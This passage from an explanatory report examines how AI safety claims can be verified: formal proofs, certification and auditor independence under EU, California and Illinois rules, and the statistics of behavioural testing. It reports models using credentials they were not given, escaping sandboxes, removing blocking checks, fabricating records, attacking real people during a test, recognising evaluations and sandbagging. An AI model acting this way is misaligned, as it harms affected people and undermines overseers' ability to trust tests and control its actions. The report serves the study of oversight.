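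A specification that looks complete can have the same gap. Tegmark and Omohundro say it is quite easy to formally specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's models used exposed logins to enter several services. A login system proven to meet that specification would still have let them in, because the credentials were valid.

Safety requirements for general-purpose AI usually depend on the word "harm", which has no agreed formal definition. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful also depends on facts about the person who receives it. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that the word is vague and that people dispute the borderline cases. They consider requiring instead that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but a verifier would then need a reliable way to read its beliefs. A requirement could also replace harm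 with something measurable, such as hospital admissions, but a capable system may then find ways to keep admissions low while people suffer at home.

Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies to the doubts about world models. The first is that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Suppose ε is one in a million and an agent acts every two seconds. It takes 43,200 actions in a day, by which point the guaranteed probability has fallen to about 96 percent. To keep the day's risk below one in 100,000, ε would have to be less than about one in four billion. An engineer might justify such a figure for an electronic circuit, but it is hard to see how anyone could justify it for a model of human behavior.

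They also argue that an AI system can only be very dangerous if it can plan reliably in the real world, which would mean that good enough world models are possible. But a model good enough for planning an attack may not be good enough for verification, because a verifier has to predict, or at least limit, the results of every plan the system might choose, not just one plan that works.

Their third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This is their best point, because an inspector can challenge a written assumption more easily than one hidden in a choice of test questions. It justifies asking developers for world models, but not treating the resulting proof as a guarantee, and Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the effort on working out what could go wrong. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), also by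 Yampolskiy, quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's warning that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. For most AI risks, gaps in biology and social science will undermine such proofs much sooner.

### Cheaper proofs

Finding proofs used to be a severe obstacle in itself. Writing and verifying seL4, a small operating system core, took people an enormous effort. Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to change this, and cited a 2022 system that could prove 82.6 percent of a collection of Metamath theorems, all of which people had already proved.

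By 2026 AI was proving theorems that people had not proved. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. One day later the proof was available in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The same month OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of efficient computation, also with a Lean version. A developer who can state exactly what a piece of software should do is now much more likely to get an affordable proof that the software does it.

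Most of Dickson's objection still holds despite this progress. Mathematicians had agreed on what the local smoothing conjecture said decades before anyone proved it. Nobody has written a comparable statement for "this chatbot does no harm", and a better prover has nothing to prove until somebody does. Dickson expected AI to help much more with proving than with modelling the world. The mathematical results of 2026 confirm that AI helps with proving, but they are little evidence of how much it helps with modelling, since they required no measurements of cells or people.

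Proofs that are easy to produce can help indirectly. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to criticise a proposed specification and to find cases in which two versions of it disagree. At the dam, for example, one version might limit the average water level over an hour and another the highest level at any moment. An AI system could quickly construct a storm in which the water stays within the first limit but exceeds the second. The engineers would still have to choose between the versions, but they would know how the two differ in practice.

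When proofs are easy to produce, it also becomes easier to prove the wrong thing. A developer under pressure could try a hundred specifications and submit the one its system happened to satisfy, with a valid proof a million lines long. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann expects that as proof search grows, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. A machine can check the proof, so an inspector should spend most of their time on the page or two that say what the developer has proved.

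### Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI is the main public attempt to build such a system. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, backs it with £59 million. David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, was the programme's first director. In early 2024, he originally planned to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through "gatekeepers", which check its actions against a world model and a specification.

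The programme has since changed course twice. In late 2025 it cancelled a competition for teams to train specialised AI for the work. Dalrymple said in an interview with ARIA (2025) that the programme would probably have selected nobody, because ordinary leading models would soon have many of the necessary skills. The £18 million set aside for that training went to software tools for writing and checking proofs.

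The second change concerned the gatekeepers. Ammann, who has taken over as director while Dalrymple stays on as an adviser, writes that international agreement on them is now less likely to come in time. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page also attributes the change to the programme's mistaken assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Gatekeepers can't protect people from a model that anyone can run without them. A law requiring proofs would have the same weakness unless it also controlled the chips, as Tegmark and Omohundro propose.

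The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity and is due to end in late 2027. As of October 2026 it was funding eight projects to test whether AI can make formally verified software practical on a large scale. Their targets include software that contains AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices. This aim is smaller than proving an AI system safe, but it has better precedents. In an earlier American military programme, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including aboard a helicopter.

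Regulators could use this work without waiting for a definition of harm. They could require a proof that an agent's sandbox has no exits except the listed ones, or that a shutdown command always reaches the power controller. Both are properties of ordinary software that people can state exactly and current tools may be able to prove. Neither proof would cover the model inside the sandbox or what the model persuaded someone outside to do.

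## Who certifies: agencies, standards and licensed auditors

Somebody has to read the page that states what a developer has proved, time the shutdown drill and run the watermark detector. This could be a government agency, a government-licensed private firm or the developer itself. A certification body is an organisation with legal authority to declare that a system meets a requirement. Proposals differ mainly over who chooses and pays this body, and what happens to a developer that doesn't use one.

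### Designs for a certifier

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016), the lawyer Matthew Scherer proposed a federal agency to certify AI systems. Developers could sell uncertified systems but would face stricter liability for the harm they caused. Suppose an AI agent deletes a clinic's records and a patient dies as a result. If the agency had certified the agent, the family would have to prove that the developer had been careless; otherwise, the developer would be liable even if it had been careful. This would give developers a reason to seek certification without the agency needing the power to ban anything. The design works less well for the largest harms, such as an epidemic, because stricter liability adds little deterrence if the damages would bankrupt the developer anyway.

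*An FDA for Algorithms* (Andrew Tutt, 2017) proposes giving an agency the power to keep products off the market. The agency would sort algorithms into classes by complexity and potential for harm. Developers of the riskiest algorithms would have to show in trials that their products were safe and effective before selling them.

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for something similar, though he based his proposal on aviation. *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes his essay. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test the largest models for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and regulators could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Limiting the tests to four risks keeps them manageable, even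 for a model with thousands of uses.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that the government license private regulators instead. In their *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the government would set the results it wants, and every developer would have to buy regulation from a licensed firm. Competition would give the firms an incentive to find cheaper and better methods, and they could pay engineers more than an agency can.

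Developers would also have a reason to pick the most lenient firm. The government would have to prevent this by measuring each firm's results and withdrawing the licences of those that did badly. That could work for frequent failures, such as chatbots giving wrong medical advice, but rare disasters provide almost no data. If a lax firm's clients together had a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the firm would have about a 90 percent chance of having no catastrophe on its record after ten years.

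### Europe's two routes

The EU's AI Act borrows a system Europe already uses for lifts and medical devices. Before a company can sell a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants, it must complete a conformity assessment. This is a documented check that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. The company then signs a declaration and applies the CE mark. For most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring, credit scoring and marking exams, the company does the whole assessment itself.

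An outside assessor, called a notified body, checks AI systems mainly in two cases. If AI is a safety component of a product that already needs outside approval, such as many medical devices, the product's usual notified body checks the AI too. Systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features also need a notified body's assessment, unless the developer has fully applied harmonised standards. Certificates last at most four or five years, depending on the kind of system, and the notified body can suspend or withdraw them sooner.

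Harmonised standards are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and a company needs a procedure or a number to know what this means in practice. If the company follows a harmonised standard, the authorities presume that it complies with the part of the Act that the standard covers.

The standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, missed their original deadline of April 2025, so companies faced an August 2026 start date without knowing in detail what many of the requirements meant. The July 2026 amendment that gave existing systems more time to add watermarks also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

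A conformity assessment checks a system against its intended purpose, and general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, do not have one. The Act therefore places duties directly on the developers of these models. The duties are heavier for models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train. Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but they do not need a certificate or a notified body. Those that sign the Code of Practice also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards.

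Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. A developer does not, however, need the office's permission to release a model. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June. They can alert the office to dangerous models.

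### California's verifiers

California's SB 813 began in 2025 as a mixture of Scherer's bargain and Hadfield and Clark's market. In the early versions, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, the attorney general would have designated private certifiers for three-year terms. A developer with a certificate would have had a full defence against claims for injury or property damage, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called civil immunity. Legislators first weakened the defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut, and then removed the presumption.

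Governor Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on September 9, 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a court can treat an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence, so developers have much less reason to volunteer for one. The law expressly does not require audits, and Senator Jerry McNerney's office, which promoted the bill, calls the framework voluntary.

The law instead requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide who is qualified to assess AI. By January 1, 2028, the agency must publish criteria for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). Applicants must submit their qualifications and their proposed tests and methods. The company being assessed may pay the IVO at reasonable market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO or ending its designation, taking into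 account problems such as false statements, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity, which matter because an assessor may hold a developer's most valuable secrets.

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. It covers everyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law, whether or not they are an IVO. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell such an audit without registering with the state, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must follow rules on independence and must not retaliate against whistleblowers on their staff. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are taking part in the audit.

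Newsom's executive order later that month, which also revived the off switch, sped up both laws. The agency must now publish the IVO criteria by May 1, 2027, and finish the main work on the registry by December 1 of that year, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). The order also asked experts whether the state should require IVOs to work inside the laboratories, and whether IVOs should verify the safety documents companies already file.

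In their November report, the experts propose making the voluntary system mandatory. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News. The state would also license IVOs and could revoke the licence of one that lacked independence or technical skill. CalMatters reports that the experts also ask the state to consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, instead of letting companies hire them. This would remove the developer's choice of regulator, which is central to the market that Hadfield, one of the four experts on the panel, proposed with Clark.

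A separate ballot initiative would have created the California AI Safety Commission. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) describes a seven-member body that would have issued and revoked annual certifications, certified independent evaluators, and in limited circumstances delayed increases in a system's capabilities. Fines could have reached 20 percent of a company's revenue from California, and executives could have gone to prison for some deliberate violations. The initiative never became law. In mid-November 2026, Newsom's experts were still recommending that the state acquire some of the same powers.

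### Published plans and compulsory audits

California's SB 53, the successor to the vetoed SB 1047, has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish for managing catastrophic risks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which experts prepared at Governor Newsom's request, had recommended third-party assessment, and a July 2025 version of SB 53 therefore included annual audits. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53*, the audits would have started late to give the young auditing industry time to grow. According to a later analysis by the same committee, legislators removed the audits to reduce opposition. The state can still prosecute a company for ignoring its own framework, but no outside auditor routinely checks whether companies follow theirs.

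New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from January 1, 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers. The audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any material departures and assess the developer's internal controls. The report must also name the people who did the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. State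 officials can read the full report, while the public gets a summary.

Congress may replace these state rules with its own. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft of June 2026, would have a federal centre license IVOs and would require large developers to hire one twice a year. The IVO would verify compliance and also judge whether the developer's safety measures were adequate, which is harder than checking whether the developer followed them. Several other states are at an earlier stage. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426*, for example, orders a study of whether to set up a framework for IVOs. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit".

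### One certification from start to finish

Suppose a state requires a certificate that a chatbot will not help people make biological weapons, and a developer applies for one. Current laws and proposals contain most of the steps this would involve, though no American law works quite like this yet.

The developer first submits a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil platforms since the early 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes several arguments an AI developer could make, for example that the model is not capable enough to cause a disaster, or that safeguards would prevent it from causing one.

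This developer chooses safeguards. Its main claim is that fewer than 1 percent of disguised requests for help with a weapon will get a dangerous answer. It reports that the model gives dangerous answers to 5 percent of such requests, and that a separate filter misses 10 percent of dangerous answers. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.5 percent, which is below the 1 percent limit.

The multiplication assumes that the two safeguards fail independently. If people disguise their requests by asking for answers in code, they may fool both the model and the filter. In the worst case, every dangerous answer the model gives would get past the filter, and the true figure would be 5 percent. A list of test scores would not reveal this assumption. A good safety case has to state it, so the assessor knows what to check.

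To see whether the two failures tend to occur together, the assessor then needs enough access to the model to collect many dangerous answers and run them through the filter. If the model gives a dangerous answer to one disguised request in 20, the assessor must send about 2,000 requests to collect 100 such answers. Evaluators often cannot send that many. They sometimes get days instead of weeks, and they may have to share one connection with a cap on requests, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026).

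The Illinois law entitles auditors to all materials reasonably necessary for their work. Anthropic's proposal for legislation would give the evaluator the developer's unredacted risk report, access to the developer's most capable models and reasonable answers to relevant questions. The evaluator would have to protect trade secrets but could otherwise publish its criticisms, including complaints about how the developer behaved during the review.

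The assessor signs a statement at the end of the audit, and its wording determines what is certified. Under AB 1405, the auditor states that the audit followed the law's rules. In Illinois, the lead auditor certifies the audit's results, which mainly concern whether the developer complied with the law and its own framework. Neither signature means that the model is safe, because a developer can faithfully follow a weak framework. A certificate for the chatbot would have to state the 1 percent claim itself, the version tested and the conditions of use.

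Even a precise certificate is worthless if nobody has examined the argument behind it. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official inquiry by Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the manufacturer had left 40 percent of the hazards open and that the independent adviser had supported the work without properly reading the reports. Those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. AI developers and their assessors could make the same mistake with a model whose earlier versions caused no trouble.

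The last step would be to revoke the chatbot's certificate if the main claim turned out to be false. California's new laws do not create such a certificate, so the state can remove an auditor from the registry or end its designation as an IVO, but it has no approval of the model to withdraw. A state that certified models would also need a rule for models whose assessor had lost its licence. In the EU, a disqualified notified body's certificates can remain valid for nine months if the national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another body takes responsibility for them.

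### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to be lenient. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories, according to CalMatters. METR itself depended on OpenAI when it investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face, using about $400,000 worth of free access to the company's models, Stan reports. The model METR used came from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

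The best evidence on whether such pressure changes results comes from factories. The Indian state of Gujarat requires an annual environmental audit of plants with a high potential for pollution. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial with 473 plants, about half of which kept this arrangement. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

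Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. About half of all plants had wrongly passed, and many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

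Some auditors worked under both arrangements during the trial, and they reported more honestly when the plant was not their customer. The reform is therefore unlikely to have worked just by attracting better auditors. But the trial combined random assignment with the central fund and the repeat measurements, so it does not show how much random assignment would achieve without them.

SB 813 forbids payments that depend on an assessment's result, which blocks the crudest form of pressure on auditors, but a company could still hire a different auditor the following year. California's idea of having the state assign auditors would prevent that and is much closer to what worked in Gujarat. Paying auditors from a central fund would complete the change, and Anthropic's proposal mentions pooled funding as one option.

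Gujarat's repeat measurements will be harder to copy. There, a second engineer could put a probe in the same chimney and compare the two readings. But two capable teams could test the same chatbot and get different results because one was better at disguising requests. A regulator could still have a second team repeat a sample of each auditor's tests from the records, but this would mainly catch false reports and would be less likely to catch an auditor who had not tried very hard.

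A regulator can also delegate certification work to the company's own staff. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had long authorised Boeing employees to approve parts of their company's designs on its behalf, and it did so for the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down after a faulty reading from one sensor.

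The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated the certification and published its final report in 2020. It found that in a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and had called the result catastrophic. Several of the employees who represented the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In a 2016 survey of these representatives, 39 percent of those who replied said they had felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about what would happen if they reported it.

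Independent AI auditors would be freer than those employees, whose salaries and promotions came from Boeing. According to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*, Newsom's order asked the experts to consider embedding an IVO in each laboratory. An auditor on site can read internal messages and question engineers the same afternoon, and someone in that position at Boeing might have learned about the simulator test. But spending every day with the engineers for years would also bring the auditor closer to the position of Boeing's employees. If California adopts the idea, the state should choose the auditors and move them regularly between companies.

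### Cost, standards and scarce experts

The July investigation suggests that serious assessments will be expensive, since $400,000 covered only the use of the models, not the investigators' salaries. But cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest developers. Illinois audits only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and $400,000 is less than a tenth of a percent of that. The objection would be stronger if Illinois extended the audits to small companies. Public agencies would also cost money. The Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that the proposed commission would need tens of millions of dollars a year, though fees and fines would generally have covered this.

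The shortage of experts is more serious. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent" when they opposed AB 1405. They wanted the profession to have agreed standards and real penalties for misconduct before the state relied on it. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded instead that California should build the missing framework. Supporters can add that few people will train for a profession with no guaranteed customers. Illinois's delay until 2028 is a reasonable compromise because it guarantees future customers and leaves time for training.

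Accounting firms could fill part of the gap quickly, and AB 1405 exempts licensed accountants from some of its rules if they meet certain conditions. Accountants know how to check whether a company follows its procedures, which is most of what Illinois requires. They are much less likely to know whether a chatbot's answer would help someone grow a dangerous pathogen. A state could pair them with biologists and security researchers, but AI companies compete to hire the same people and can usually pay more.

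A shortage of auditors also weakens random assignment. If only two firms in the country can test for biological risks, a developer will know that its auditor is one of the two, and the state will hesitate to revoke either firm's licence. Governments could reduce this dependence by employing some testers themselves, as the EU's AI Office can.

TechNet, a trade association, objects that states may write different standards, forcing developers to pay for several audits that do little to improve safety. SB 813 partly addresses this by requiring the agency to align its criteria with existing ones where feasible and to accept similar audits done for other purposes. A single federal system would address it better, but only if Congress passed one at least as demanding as Illinois's.

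Some critics who worry about extinction think that audits demand too little. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that experts cannot agree on how to make AGI safe, so companies should have to prove their systems safe before they continue. It objects that looking for problems in a finished model wrongly puts the burden of proof on the evaluator. A commenter replied that evaluators' work had helped to get the existing regulations passed, which is a fair defence of evaluators but does not address the burden of proof. A regulator could shift that burden to companies without requiring mathematical proof, by refusing a licence whenever the safety case left the assessor in doubt. California and Illinois do not go that far, since neither requires an auditor's approval before release.

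## Testing behaviour to see whether the feature is there

Much of an auditor's job is giving a model tasks and watching what it does. Suppose a law says that an AI agent must never use a password that nobody gave it. This rule is about how the agent tends to behave, so the auditor has to put the agent in situations where it might break the rule and see whether it does.

### Counting failures

In one such situation, the agent has to repair a database, and the quickest way to finish would be to use an administrator's password stored in a nearby file. A language model's word choices are partly random, so the agent may leave the password alone nine times and use it the tenth. The auditor therefore runs each situation repeatedly, and a person or a grading program reads the records and counts the failures.

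Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test of this kind run by Anthropic. It used more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, and a model could solve most of them only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39 percent for the older Mythos 5. Chance could move a result like 3.1 percent by about 0.8 points either way, so the test can't show which of the two newer models is safer, but both clearly did far better than Mythos 5. These percentages don't measure how often a model breaks out in ordinary work, because Anthropic chose scenarios likely to prompt an escape.

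The law in the example says "never", so the auditor hopes to count no failures at all. Even a clean record leaves some doubt. If the model fails with probability p each time, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is

(1 − p)^n

The highest failure rate p that still leaves a 5 percent chance of a clean record over n tests is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives the earlier figure of about 300 shutdown drills.

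After 10,000 tests without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95 percent confidence, is 3 in 10,000. A popular model might handle a billion uses a day, which would put the limit at 300,000 failures a day, though the true number could be zero. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the auditor would need three billion tests without a failure.

The formula also holds only if the tests are independent. If the 10,000 tests consist of 100 situations run 100 times each, and the model nearly always does the same thing in the same situation, the auditor has in effect run only 100 tests, and the limit is closer to 3 percent. Grading errors also affect the limit, which doubles if the grader misses half of all failures.

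An auditor can also search for failures instead of sampling. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes giving "auditor" agents a great deal of computing power to look for misbehaviour. They change a task, watch the model's response and adapt the next attempt. They have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress and made up replacement records without telling the user. One such discovery proves that a model can break the rule. But a search that finds nothing doesn't put a limit of 3/n on the failure rate, since the attempts depend on one another and nobody knows how often such situations come up in real use.

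Even with perfect grading and independent tests, the 3/n bound on the failure rate applies to real use only if the tests resemble it. That assumption can fail badly, as it did when carmakers sold diesel cars that met emissions limits in tests but far exceeded them on the road.

### The Volkswagen case

American regulators used to measure a car's exhaust mainly in a laboratory, where the car stood on rollers and a driver followed a fixed schedule of speeds. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected these tests from signals such as the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed and how long the engine had been running. A car on rollers accelerates and brakes while the steering wheel barely moves, which almost never happens on a road. When the signals matched a test, the software ran the pollution controls fully, and otherwise it cut them back.

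The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars sold in the United States. The engineers put portable measuring equipment in three cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog. A Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the limit, and a BMW mostly stayed within it. Both Volkswagens had met the limit in a California laboratory.

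The engineers published their results in 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update, but California's regulators tested the updated cars and still found too much pollution. The company did not admit what it had done until September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its 2016 diesel models. The US Environmental Protection Agency said that about 482,000 cars in the country had the software and emitted up to 40 times the limit. Volkswagen put the worldwide total at about 11 million. The European Union made a road test part of the approval of new models from 2017, although it initially let them emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road.

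The Volkswagen case shows that a product can pass every official test and fail in nearly all ordinary use. It is a less useful guide to how this would happen with AI, because no developer would need to intend it. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software on purpose, so investigators could look for code, emails and people to blame. AI developers do much of a model's safety training in artificial situations, which may teach it to behave well mainly in situations that look artificial. A law against deliberate cheating would not cover this, and a search of the company's emails would find no evidence of a plan to cheat.

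The road test also worked because the software could not detect portable equipment in the boot. A language model, however, processes everything the tester shows it, so the clumsy details of an invented company or a password left too conveniently in view could reveal that it is being tested.

### When the model recognises the test

Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is, or may be, under test. Suppose a model recognises 96 percent of the auditor's 10,000 tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other 400 tests provide evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. Dividing 3 by 400 gives a limit of 0.75 percent, 25 times the earlier limit.

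| Share of 10,000 clean tests that the model recognises | Informative tests | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day the tests can't rule out, at a billion uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 0.06% | 600,000 |
| 96% | 400 | 0.75% | 7.5 million |
| 99.9% | 10 | 26% | 260 million |

If a model recognises half of its tests, the limit only doubles, but the tests provide almost no evidence as recognition approaches 100 percent. The auditor also doesn't know which 400 tests were informative, and they could be ones in which the model had little reason to break the rule.

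The table assumes that the model never mistakes real use for a test. If it also suspected a test in 96 percent of real uses, and behaved well in those, the limit for all its uses would go back to 0.03 percent. An auditor therefore needs to know how often a model suspects a test in real use as well as in tests, because a high figure for tests alone doesn't show that the results are misleading.

### Measurements from late 2026

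The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) reported that models were distinguishing tests from real use more often, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. Later measurements point the same way, but they measure different things.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests models before release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96 percent of cases. Considering the possibility is weaker than recognising the test, because a model could raise the idea, dismiss it and carry on as usual.

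*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes Anthropic's own, narrower measurement from the company's system card, the document it publishes about a new model's safety. An automated investigator used tools that read the model's internal activity to examine records of its behaviour in Anthropic's audits, and a judging program scored each record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 percent of records, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. An auditor would need that estimate, because awareness could have made the model's choice better or worse.

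OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than the older GPT-6 Astra did, according to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests. Mowshowitz interprets the similar scores as a step backwards, because he expects test results to become more misleading over time.

All three organisations could be undercounting. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes a 2026 risk report in which Anthropic said that models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that its methods for measuring this are imperfect.

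### Better or worse behaviour under test

In 2025, Anthropic found some evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves better when it suspects a test. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the model called out the testers or refused to answer in about 13 percent of cases, and generally behaved unusually well once it had noticed. Anthropic then suppressed internal activity linked to ideas such as fake or suspicious content. The model mentioned tests much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its improvement. Anthropic suspected that recognising a test reminded the model of its ethical principles, and that the model was not trying to fool the tester.

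OpenAI has since found the opposite pattern among models that often reason about the test itself, which respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so such a test can help a buyer choose the safer of two models. It is much less helpful to a regulator who has to decide whether a model fails less than once in a million uses, because the ranking can be right even when both models' measured failure rates are wrong.

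A model can also do harm because it believes that nothing around it is real. During a test of its hacking skills at AISI in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected with the test by tampering with software they relied on. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on unsound grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly.

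Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model has reasoned that it is in a simulation. This is sensible, because a model that is wrong about whether it is in a simulation during a test can also be wrong about it in use. An auditor should therefore count a failure in full whether or not the model suspected a test, but give a pass less weight if it did.

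A model might deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that hid its knowledge of pathogens, for example, could avoid the stricter safeguards that a high score would bring. Business Standard reports Anthropic's warning that a model might choose to do this, or that people might instruct it to. A developer that gave such an instruction would be cheating the test much as Volkswagen did when it programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions during testing.

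### What testing can't establish

Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (May 2026) that regulators want tests to prove things that tests can't prove. By behavioural assurance they mean evidence from a model's observable behaviour, including how it responds to attacks by hired testers. They think such evidence can't establish that a model has no hidden objectives, that it shows no early signs of escaping human control, or that its ability to cause a catastrophe stays within limits. A model that conceals a hidden objective during every test produces the same results as a model that has none, so more tests of this kind wouldn't distinguish the two.

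They accept that testing is sufficient to verify limits on bias and robustness to specified changes in the input, and to show that a model has a particular ability. One success is enough to show an ability, such as designing a working exploit. Proving that a model lacks an ability is much harder, because the model may be sandbagging or the testers may have asked in the wrong way.

In AISI's tests, neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. But AISI cautioned that it had covered a limited number of scenarios and couldn't rule out that the models behaved differently because they knew they were being tested.

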